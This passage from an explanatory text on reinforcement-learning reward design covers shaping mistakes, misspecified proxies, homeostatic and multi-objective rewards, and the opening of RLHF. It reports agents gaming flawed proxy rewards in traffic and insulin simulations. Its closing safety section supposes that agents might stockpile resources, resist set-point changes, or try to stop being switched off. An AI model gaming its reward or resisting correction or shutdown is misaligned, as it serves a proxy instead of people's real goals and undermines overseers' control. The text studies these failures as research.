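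The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring how well that policy fed the animal. They counted the reward as valid for a layout if its policy did as well there as the best policy for the true objective. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83 per cent) were valid. Only 14 (47 per cent) were also valid with food and water in opposite corners.

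All but one of the participants (97 per cent) shaped their rewards. They did not need to, because every available algorithm could learn from the true objective, [0, 0, 1, 1].

The transcripts suggest why so many rewards failed. Most participants (83 per cent) gave higher numbers to states they judged better, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over a run. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that suffering both was worst. The best policy for the resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], is to drink water indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also attributes many cases of reward hacking to people misjudging the cumulative effect of small rewards.

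A professional team with more than an hour might catch some of these mistakes, but few real tasks have only four numbers to choose and a true objective that everyone knows.

A reward can rank the states correctly and still produce a poor policy, because the sizes of the gaps between the rewards also matter. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Tiered Reward* on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. They drew 1,000 random rewards in the obvious order, with lava lowest, ordinary squares in the middle and the goal highest. For 90.5 per cent of them, the resulting policy failed even a very weak standard, because some other policy was at least as good at both reaching the goal early and avoiding lava, and better in some respect.

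One of their bad examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever costs 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, so an agent that expects a long journey may do better to jump into the lava. Zhou and colleagues prove that a simple rule prevents such mistakes when reaching the goal or the lava ends the run:

reward for lava < (reward for an ordinary square) / (1 − γ) < reward for the goal

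The middle term is the return from wandering forever. The rule does not apply directly to Hungry Thirsty because eating and drinking do not end the run. The designer therefore has to work out the return the animal would get from each way of behaving.

### Why the animal stays at the water

One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. The order again looks sensible, since a hungry, thirsty animal gets the lowest reward and a comfortable one gets the highest. Booth and colleagues found that this reward was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite corners. A short calculation with the smallest and largest distances on the 4 × 4 grid, 3 and 9 steps, shows why.

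Suppose the animal stays at the water and drinks whenever it becomes thirsty, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. On average, it spends ten steps hungry but not thirsty, with a reward of 0.5 on each, and then one step hungry and thirsty, with a reward of −0.05. Its average reward is therefore 4.95 / 11 = 0.45 per step. Even if it were never thirsty, it could not average more than 0.5, because it never eats.

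Alternatively, the animal can set off for the food after every drink, turn back if it becomes thirsty on the way, and otherwise eat until thirst returns. When the food is 3 steps away, it arrives in time on 72.9 per cent of trips (0.9³). On average, a successful trip consists of:

- four steps hungry but not thirsty, earning 2.0 in total
- nine steps neither hungry nor thirsty, earning 9.0
- one step on which it has just eaten but has become thirsty, earning 0.5
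- three steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, earning −0.15

This gives 11.35 over 17 steps. The same calculation for both distances, including the trips on which the animal turns back, gives:

| | 3 steps apart | 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reach the food in time | 72.9% | 38.7% |
| Average successful trip | 11.35 in 17 steps | 14.05 in 29 steps |
| Average failed trip | 0.82 in 4.9 steps | 1.89 in 9.6 steps |
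| Reward per step from cycling | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step from staying | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent earns more reward by cycling when the distance is 3 steps, but more by staying when it is 9. Staying is the worst possible result under the true objective, whereas cycling would keep the agent free of hunger on about 23 per cent of steps even at the longer distance.

These are long-run averages, calculated without discounting or the 200-step limit and assuming that thirst never returns on the same step the animal drinks. Changing these details would shift the numbers slightly.

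The problem is the reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. If the other three values stay the same, cycling beats staying only when this value is below about 0.76 at a distance of 3 steps and below about 0.38 at 9 steps. A designer who tested only the shorter distance would see nothing wrong. Subtracting 0.5 from all four values would not help, because every run has the same length and every policy would lose the same amount. The participant who submitted this reward was one of the few who had seen the danger and had told the researchers that a positive value here would encourage the animal to collect reward at the water.

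Potential-based shaping is a safer way to signal to the animal that drinking is useful. The designer can keep [0, 0, 1, 1] as the reward and set Φ to 0.5 when the animal is not thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 0.99, shaping then adds 0.495 when the animal quenches its thirst, subtracts 0.5 when it becomes thirsty, and subtracts 0.005 for each step it stays free of thirst. The animal gets an immediate signal when it drinks but cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly getting thirsty and drinking.

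### One reward under different algorithms

A valid reward can still work badly with a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by how well the animals ate during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also ranked 107 of the experts' rewards under Q-learning and three neural-network methods (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

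They used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings. Ties aside, this is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
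| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 0.13 |
| Other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Even at the highest figure, 0.25, the two algorithms disagreed about the order of more than a third of the pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each score averaged only ten runs. The scores also cover all of training, so a reward that teaches the right behaviour, but slowly, gets a low rank. But some differences were too large to be noise. When the researchers trained 1,000 more agents per setting on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the total number of steps without hunger was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

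The experts also tuned their rewards too closely to one set-up. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. One of them tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which under DDQN kept the animal free of hunger for about 28 steps per run over all of training, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept it free of hunger for about 0.2. A designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should therefore test the reward again. Comparing two algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them is also unfair to the other.

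### Flawed proxies in traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment

In Hungry Thirsty the designers knew the objective and encoded it badly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the reward leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, and scored them on a separate true reward. The agents were small by later standards, but researchers still use the tasks to test remedies for reward hacking. Three of the proxies show how the mistakes differed:

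| Task | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | What the larger agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys and little acceleration | Average speed replaced journey time | Stopped the cars they controlled from joining the highway |
| Pandemic | Health, the economy and political cost | No political cost | Imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk replaced cost | Gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but raised the total cost |

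The traffic task is an early version of the blocked on-ramps in *Correlated Proxies*. Smaller agents merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents above a certain size did not merge. The behaviour changed abruptly, so a designer who had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning.

In the pandemic task, the agent chose each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions on a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. It saw test results but not the true number of infections. The larger agents acted earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, but Pan and colleagues argue that strict rules without visible signs of an outbreak could cause public unrest, which the proxy did not count.

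In the insulin task, the agent decided every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy measured the patient's health risk. For a patient with little money, Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the expected cost of insulin and emergency visits. At their prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per visit, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger agents used so much extra insulin that the savings on visits did not cover its cost.

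*Correlated Proxies* later reversed this task, treating health risk as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that an agent trained on that proxy sacrifices the patient's health to save money. The simulator is much the same in both versions, and no simulator can determine whether an agent is hacking its reward, because that depends on whose objective counts as the true one.

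Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the agents grew. Of the four proxies that only gave something the wrong weight, one was harmful, and another became harmful with longer training. Three of the four that omitted or replaced a quantity were harmful, as was the only one that measured the right quantity, the speed of cars, in too small an area near the merge. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest checking the list of attributes before fine-tuning the weights.

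### When the best reward differs from the goal

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. This would rule out rewarding the animal for drinking. Booth and colleagues point out that one algorithm in the same textbook breaks this rule by adding a bonus for trying actions the agent has not tried recently.

There is a good argument for breaking the rule. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the designer's goal from the reward that the agent learns from. They then define the optimal reward problem:

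best reward = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r in an environment drawn at random, and F scores that history by the designer's goal. The goal is one of the candidates for r, so learning from the best reward never scores worse than learning from the goal. It may score better, because a real agent has limited time, memory and foresight.

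In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a grid with two boxes. To eat, it has to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step. There is no food for the first half of its life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and scored each by how much the agent ate. The best one gave the highest reward for having eaten, but it also gave a smaller penalty for opening a box (−0.01) than for other hungry states (−0.05). Agents with this reward practised opening boxes before there was any food, so they were ready when it appeared. Some other rewards led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents ate less.

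Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on agents with specific limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It cannot see a worm until it reaches it, and it does not remember which corridors it has just checked. The designer's goal is worms eaten. The researchers compared that goal, used directly as the reward, with the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place:

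| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Able to keep track of where the worm might be | 0.1153 |

A bird agent whose designer wanted it to eat worms did far worse than chance when it was rewarded only for eating them. The best mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. A designer would be unlikely to guess these weights from the goal alone. The novelty reward does more than speed up learning, because the bird always has to keep searching.

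Whether the extra reward helps depends on how the agent is limited. In another version, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, rewarding it only for eating was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, so the case for a different reward should weaken as agents become more capable.

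These results support writing the outcome down separately more than mixing it with advice. Both groups found their unusual rewards by training an agent on each candidate and measuring the designer's goal directly. Other designers can do the same when the goal is as easy to measure as a count of worms. In sepsis treatment, a designer has no such score to check whether departing from the goal has helped.

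## Balancing several needs in a hand-written reward

In Hungry Thirsty, water matters only because a thirsty animal cannot eat. Suppose instead that the animal has food and water levels that both fall over time, and that the designer wants to keep both at 10. The reward now has to express how a shortage of one compares with a shortage of the other.

The obvious formula is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × food eaten + w₂ × water drunk

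Suppose the animal has ten steps and can take one unit of food or water on each. With weights of 1 for food and 0.9 for water, ten units of food earn 10 and five units of each earn 9.5, so the best policy is never to drink. Changing the weights can change which need the animal neglects, but it can't make the balanced plan better than both extremes, because five units of each earn 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is halfway between 10w₁ and 10w₂.

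Economists call two goods perfect substitutes if a fixed amount of one always makes up for the lack of the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) point out in *BioBlue* that adding up rewards is adequate only for such goods. Food and water are not perfect substitutes, so the designer needs another way to combine their rewards.

### Distance from set points

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a reward based on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal states steady. They offer it as a theory of how animals learn, and first set it out in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), but a designer can use the same formula for an artificial agent. It starts with the drive, which measures how far all the internal states are from their set points:

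D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first need and h₁* is its set point. The designer chooses the numbers n and m. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

reward at step t = D(t) − D(t+1)

With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, also called the Euclidean distance. (The 2014 paper gives n = m = 1 for this case, but those values simply add up the deviations. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct ones.)

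Suppose the set points are (10, 10) and the animal is at (4, 9), so it is very hungry and slightly thirsty. Its drive is √(6² + 1²) = 6.08. A unit of food lowers the drive to √(5² + 1²) = 5.10 and earns 0.98. A unit of water lowers it to 6.00 and earns only 0.08. Other versions of the drive give different rewards:

| Drive | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the deviations (n = m = 1) | 1 | 1 |
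| Euclidean distance (n = m = 2) | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Sum of the squared deviations (n = 2, m = 1) | 11 | 1 |

All three give a negative reward for eating once the food level has reached 10, so the animal cannot make up for thirst by overeating. But only the last two give priority to the larger shortage.

With the Euclidean distance, a unit of water that would earn 1 if the animal were not hungry earns less when it is. With squared deviations, the water earns 1 in either case. Keramati and Gutkin want one need to reduce the reward for meeting another, because real needs compete in this way. For example, a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. They therefore choose n > m > 1, which also makes the agent avoid risks, since many small deviations are then penalised less than a rare large one. A designer who is not modelling an animal may prefer squares, which keep the needs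 independent.

The designer has to supply a set point and a scale for each need, as well as the two exponents. The scales determine the relative importance of the needs, as the weights did before. If the designer measured water in tenths of a unit, the deviation of 1 would become 10, and water would become more urgent than food.

The reward code also needs access to the internal states, or at least an estimate of how each outcome will change them. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate this from taste and smell. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. With an estimate, the code can give reward immediately, but the estimate can be wrong. Saccharin tastes nourishing but contains no calories, so an agent that relies on taste gets reward for eating it while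 its real need stays the same.

### What the rewards add up to

Rewarding each fall in the drive might seem to encourage an agent to let its drive rise so that it can earn reward by lowering it again. Writing out the discounted return shows why this does not pay:

return = [D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

D(1) appears twice, once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, so together the two terms come to −(1 − γ)D(1). D(2) appears with −γ and γ², which come to −γ(1 − γ)D(2). Collecting every term in this way gives

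return = D(0) − (1 − γ) × [D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

The agent cannot change D(0), so the policy with the highest return is the one with the lowest discounted sum of later drives. This is Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem. It requires γ to be less than 1, as a comparison of two runs shows:

| Drive at each step | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0, 0, 0, … | 6 | 5.70 |
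| 6, 9, 3, 0, 0, … | 6 | 4.83 |

Without discounting, only the first and last values of the drive affect the total reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid the detour through 9. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, but this conclusion depends on rewarding changes in the drive. An agent penalized by D at every step would avoid the detour even without discounting.

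A designer who knows potential-based shaping might be tempted to put the discount factor inside the reward and use D(t) − γD(t+1). This would be a serious mistake. The return becomes

[D(0) − γD(1)] + γ[D(1) − γD(2)] + γ²[D(2) − γD(3)] + … = D(0)

The formula is pure shaping, with a potential of −D and no underlying reward, so the terms cancel as before. On an unlimited run with a bounded drive, only D(0) remains, and every policy has the same return, including one that starves. The link to Keramati and Gutkin's reward becomes clear when it is split in two:

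D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

The first part is shaping. Only the second part, a small penalty for being away from the set points, affects which policy is best. With γ = 0.99 and a drive of 6, that penalty is 0.06 per step.

The designer could also drop the shaping and use a reward of −D(t+1). On an unlimited run this has the same best policy, but if the animal can die, dying early may give a higher total reward than staying hungry, just as jumping into lava could score higher than wandering. With Keramati and Gutkin's reward, ending a run gives the same total reward as staying at the final drive level forever. This doesn't favour dying, but a designer who considers death worse than permanent hunger still has to add a penalty for it.

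### Diminishing returns

Some quantities have no natural set point. A delivery company always wants more parcels delivered, though each extra parcel may matter less than the one before. A concave function, which rises more and more slowly, can express this. Suppose the animal's score for each need is ln(1 + x), where x is the amount taken over the ten steps. Ten units of food and no water score ln 11 = 2.40, while five units of each score 2 × ln 6 = 3.58.

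The balance also becomes less sensitive to the weights. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the best split is about 5.3 units of food and 4.7 of water, whereas the weighted sum led the animal to take no water. The designer still has to choose the weights or scales and the shape of each curve, but a small mistake now changes behaviour only slightly.

The function must apply to the running total. If the designer applied it to each step's intake, every unit would earn ln 2 regardless of how much the animal had already consumed, and the incentive to balance would disappear. Both the agent and the reward code therefore need to track the totals.

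Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, studied functions that also penalise losses heavily. The most successful was

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

A gain of 3 is worth 1.39, and a loss of 3 is worth −19.1. To make up for that loss on one objective, the agent would need a gain of nearly 200 million on another. The exponential strongly discourages sacrificing one objective for another, but it also makes the scale of x very important.

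### Thresholds and priorities

A designer who does not want the agent to trade one need for another can rank them. Suppose water comes first, with a threshold of 8. The agent chooses the option with the most water, counting anything above 8 as 8, and uses food only to break ties. It prefers water at 8 and food at 3 to water at 7.9 and food at 10. The designer has to choose the order and the threshold, but not an exchange rate between water and food.

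This is appropriate only if the threshold marks a real danger, because the animal will give up any amount of food for a tiny improvement in water just below the threshold, but none for an improvement just above it. If water can never quite reach the threshold of 8, the animal may starve while trying to raise it.

Smith and colleagues compared their function with a threshold method on small grid tasks. In Breakable Bottles, an agent carries bottles to a destination and may drop and break one on the way. In Doors, it can take a short cut but should close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, it has to move a box without pushing it into a corner. One reward measured progress on the task and another penalised damage. The researchers then multiplied one of the two by 100 to see how much the methods depended on scale. The scores are averages over 5,000 training episodes:

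| Task | Change | Log and exponential | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | None | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Breakable Bottles | Task reward × 100 | 5.38 | 2.04 |
| Breakable Bottles | Damage penalty × 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 |
| Doors | None | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Doors | Task reward × 100 | 4.94 | 4.01 |
| Doors | Damage penalty × 100 | 2.98 | 2.06 |
| Sokoban | None | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Sokoban | Task reward × 100 | 10.86 | 9.90 |
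| Sokoban | Damage penalty × 100 | 2.97 | 10.67 |

The log and exponential function performed well when the task reward was inflated, but badly in two of the three tasks when the penalty was inflated. By the end of training, the two methods performed almost equally well, so the scores mainly reflect mistakes made while learning. The scores also depend on a fixed weighted sum of progress and damage, which the researchers describe as arbitrary, even though the study was comparing alternatives to weighted sums.

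### Hard constraints

A constraint lets the designer state a limit directly, such as "eat as much as possible, but let water fall below 3 on no more than 5 per cent of steps". The designer supplies the quantity to limit and the limit, and the learning algorithm finds the weight. A common method gives the agent

reward = food eaten − λ × (1 if water is below 3, otherwise 0)

and adjusts λ during training. If water is too low on 8 per cent of steps, λ rises. If it is too low on only 2 per cent, λ falls, but never below zero.

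This is still a weighted sum, so it can have the same problem with extremes. Suppose the ten-step animal must drink at least four units, and the algorithm adjusts a bonus for drinking. If the bonus is slightly too small, the animal only eats, and if it is slightly too large, the animal only drinks. The algorithm may then alternate between the two, meeting the minimum on average without finding a single balanced policy.

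A limit on the average can also allow dangerous runs. An animal that is never thirsty in nineteen runs and always thirsty in the twentieth meets the 5 per cent limit. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising until the agent ignores food. The designer should therefore check that the constraint is achievable and decide whether it must hold on average or in every run.

### A separate learner for each need

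The designer can also leave the rewards separate. One learner estimates how much future food each action will bring, another does the same for water, and a final rule chooses an action from their estimates. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) argues for this design. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which a modular agent regulated many internal states, with each module learning its own policy from its own reward.

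The designer supplies a reward for each need and the rule for combining the learners' estimates. Adding the estimates can fail. Suppose an animal with three needs stands where three corridors meet, and each corridor leads to a different resource 5 steps away. Each resource is worth 1, and γ = 0.9. Each learner assumes that the animal will head straight for that learner's resource from the next step onwards.

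If the animal enters the first corridor, it reaches that resource at step 5, and the other two learners estimate that they will reach theirs at step 7. The estimates add up to 0.9⁵ + 2 × 0.9⁷ = 1.55. If it waits, all three learners estimate that they will reach their resource at step 6, and the total is 3 × 0.9⁶ = 1.59. Waiting has the higher total, and the same is true on the next step, so the animal never moves. This happens because each learner estimates reward as if it controlled the animal. Each should instead estimate the reward that will follow from what the whole animal does, which would make waiting forever worth nothing.

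### Experiments with homeostatic agents

Keramati and Gutkin tested in simulation whether an agent could learn to stay near its set point without first visiting dangerous states. The agent had one internal state, which it could raise or lower by one unit at each step. Starting 30 units from the set point, it never went more than 40 units away in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. However, the task made dangerous states easier to avoid because the agent could always undo its last move.

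Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, criticise another simplification in the original theory, that the internal state stays still when the agent does nothing. An agent that has reached its set point therefore never needs to act again. They add a body whose resources run down continuously and fatigue that forces the agent to rest. Their agent has to keep regulating itself, and it learned to do so in their simulations.

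Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether an agent would look after a need that belonged to another agent. In their simplest task, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each has either high or low energy. High energy becomes low with probability 0.1 at each step, and only food restores it. The first agent can eat or pass the food to its partner, and the run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row. In some versions the first agent's drive included its partner's:

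D = D(own energy) + 0.5 × D(partner's energy)

Without this coupling, agents rarely passed food, even if they could see their partner's energy. With it, they learned to keep themselves and their partners alive. Coupled agents that could not see their partner's energy passed food indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

In a harder version, the first agent had to carry food along a row of five squares. It also had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, using what it had learned about its own. Each result below is an average over 20 training runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval:

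| First agent | Steps before either agent's energy left the safe range |
|---|---|
| Observes its partner's inferred energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 |
| Coupled, does not observe its partner's energy | 2,147 ± 558 |
| Coupled, observes its partner's inferred energy | 2,812 ± 368 |

Energy fell by 0.003 per step and the safe range ended at −1, so a partner that started at its set point of 0 would have lasted about 333 steps without food. The uncoupled agents apparently gave almost no help. Information about a need does not motivate an agent to meet it unless the reward includes the need. But the coupling is a weighted sum of drives, and the designer had to choose the weight of 0.5.

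### Eight benchmarks for bounded and competing needs

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025; early versions co-authored with Joel Pyykkö) presents eight small grid environments that test many of these ideas. In the homeostasis tasks, agents lose points for having too little or too much food or drink. Other tasks add gold and silver, food that grows back slowly, dangers to avoid, or a second agent that needs the same food.

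Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms with three network designs each, for about a million steps per trial. The table shows one of the better learners, a DQN with a simple network, alongside an agent that acted at random, the language model GPT-4o mini and a program with hand-written rules. The layout changed between episodes:

| Environment | Random | DQN | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
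|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger tiles | −1.15 | 19.47 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | −3.81 | 19.00 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food sustainability | 9.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| The same, with gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
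| Food sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN found food and avoided danger, but it did no better than chance at food homeostasis, which meant keeping its food level within a range. Simple rules kept it within range, so the task was achievable. Training and testing on the same fixed layout raised DQN's homeostasis score only to −72.91. The random agent scored highest on the sustainability task because it found food slowly enough for the food to spread.

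The simplest explanation for some of the homeostasis scores is that the agents neither ate nor drank, rather than that they ate without limit. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two, and several of the agents trained on fixed layouts had exactly the same scores. Overindulgence is unlikely to explain the doubling, because an agent cannot overindulge in food and water at the same time. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per environment.

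Pihlakas and Kuriakose later removed the grid and gave language models the numbers as text. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps per task. At each step the model received its full history and a separate reward for each objective, then chose how much to consume. Both models usually kept one level near its target. With two independent levels, they often began well but then let one get further and further from its target.

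In one run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at almost every step, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. The resource's level ended 10,978 above its target of 100. At step 99, consumption earned 325 points, while the penalty for excess was about 110,000. The model's input included both numbers.

A task with diminishing returns produced a similar failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing ten units fairly evenly between two totals, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Adding another ten units to the larger total would have earned about 0.9 points, compared with 6.3 for the smaller one. A hint about balancing improved the results, but failures still occurred.

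Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models copied patterns in their own earlier answers, or that their training had favoured unlimited maximisation. The steady increases of 5 fit the first explanation well. The researchers did not train the models on these rewards. Clearly displaying a bounded reward did not reliably produce bounded behaviour in these two models, but the researchers published selected runs without overall failure rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. It is also unclear whether newer models have the same problem.

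### Wrong and changing set points

A homeostatic reward can also fail because a set point is wrong. Suppose the designer gives water a set point of 20, although the animal's body can hold only 10. Food has a correct set point of 10. The drive is the sum of squared deviations from the set points, and the reward is the reduction in drive. When water is at 9 and food is at 5, drinking one unit gives a reward of 11² − 10² = 21, and eating one unit gives 5² − 4² = 9. The animal therefore drinks, even though its water is nearly full and its food is half depleted. With the correct set point for water, drinking would give a reward of only 1, and the animal would eat first.

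Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, warns that an agent can devote all its attention to an unreachable objective because that objective is always the furthest from its target. He suggests that agents will sometimes have to abandon such objectives. A designer can prevent some of these cases by checking that the agent can reach all the set points at the same time.

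Exact set points can also be too strict. An agent that always attends to whichever need is slightly less satisfied may spend most of its time walking between food and water. Allowing a range around each target can help. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's language-model tests, the penalty began only when a level was more than 10 units from its target.

A higher body temperature can help the body recover from an infection. Yoshida and colleagues point out that this does not always require a new set point, because an agent that minimises its drive over a long period may accept a temporary fever to recover sooner. When the set point does change, the agent should observe its current value as part of the state.

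A change in the set point can produce reward by itself. Suppose the state is 6 and the set point drops from 10 to 6. The drive falls from 4 to 0, so the agent earns 4 without doing anything. Using the old set point for both drives in that step would remove this unearned reward, but the agent could then earn 4 by moving from 6 to 10 when the set point is 10, another 4 by moving back when it is 6, and so on with every change. Computing each drive with the set point in force at that time avoids this accumulation and preserves the formula for the return. Neither version is safe if the agent can influence the set point.

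### Do bounded goals make agents safer?

Pihlakas argues that an agent has less reason to go to extremes if its goals have set points. An agent rewarded for making as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to make more, whereas one with a target of 100 can stop there and is penalized for making too many. If the agent has several needs, an extreme effort to satisfy one will probably disturb the others. Once all of them are satisfied, it can stop acting. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept new instructions more easily, because less is at stake in each goal and its design assumes that set points may change.

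The main objection is that a limit on the goal does not limit the effort an agent makes to be sure of achieving it. Suppose an animal's food store has a 1 per cent chance of running out, which would raise its drive by 10. The expected loss is 0.1. If doubling the store halves the risk, the first doubling reduces the expected loss by 0.05, the second by 0.025 and the third by 0.0125. Every further doubling still reduces it, so if storage carries no penalty, the agent should keep expanding the store forever. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has made 100 paperclips and keeps recounting them.

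Pihlakas discusses one form of this problem, in which an AI uses enormous resources to verify that it is safe. He replies that safety checks also need diminishing returns. In the storage example, the savings already diminish, but the agent stops because of a penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 per doubling, it stops after three doublings. A broader solution is therefore to make resource use one of the agent's needs, with its own limit. This could work for land, energy or money if the designer includes them, but the agent would still have no reason to limit its use of anything the designer forgot.

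The claim that a satisfied agent will rest is also doubtful for agents that plan ahead. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a signal appeared before alcohol lowered the agent's body temperature. The agent learned to warm itself when the signal appeared, while its temperature was still normal. An agent that expects future shortages may likewise stockpile food while it is full, or try to prevent someone from switching it off. Resting is the best policy only if the drawbacks of acting now outweigh the reduction in later deviations.

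Changing the set point creates another problem. An agent that judges the future by its present set point of 10 has a reason to resist a change to 5, because its future self would then move away from 10. If it instead expects to be rewarded under whatever set point is in force, it has a reason to encourage changes that make its needs easier to satisfy. Pihlakas wants agents to neither resist nor cause such changes, but acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

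## Learning a reward model from comparisons

A designer with no good basis for choosing set points and scales can instead learn the reward from comparisons between runs. Researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the comparisons.

To compare two behaviours, a labeller only has to recognise the better one. Yu and colleagues list demonstrations and goal states as other things a reward model can learn from, but a demonstration requires somebody who can perform the task, and few people can steer a robot with dozens of joints. A goal state requires somebody who can describe the finished result.

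### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They started with an untrained policy and an untrained reward model and repeated five steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. A program cuts short clips, known as segments, from the trajectories and puts them in pairs.
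3. A labeller watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
4. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model's output as the reward.

The fourth step uses the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model assigns a number to every step, and R(A) is the sum of those numbers over clip A. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers A to B is

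P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

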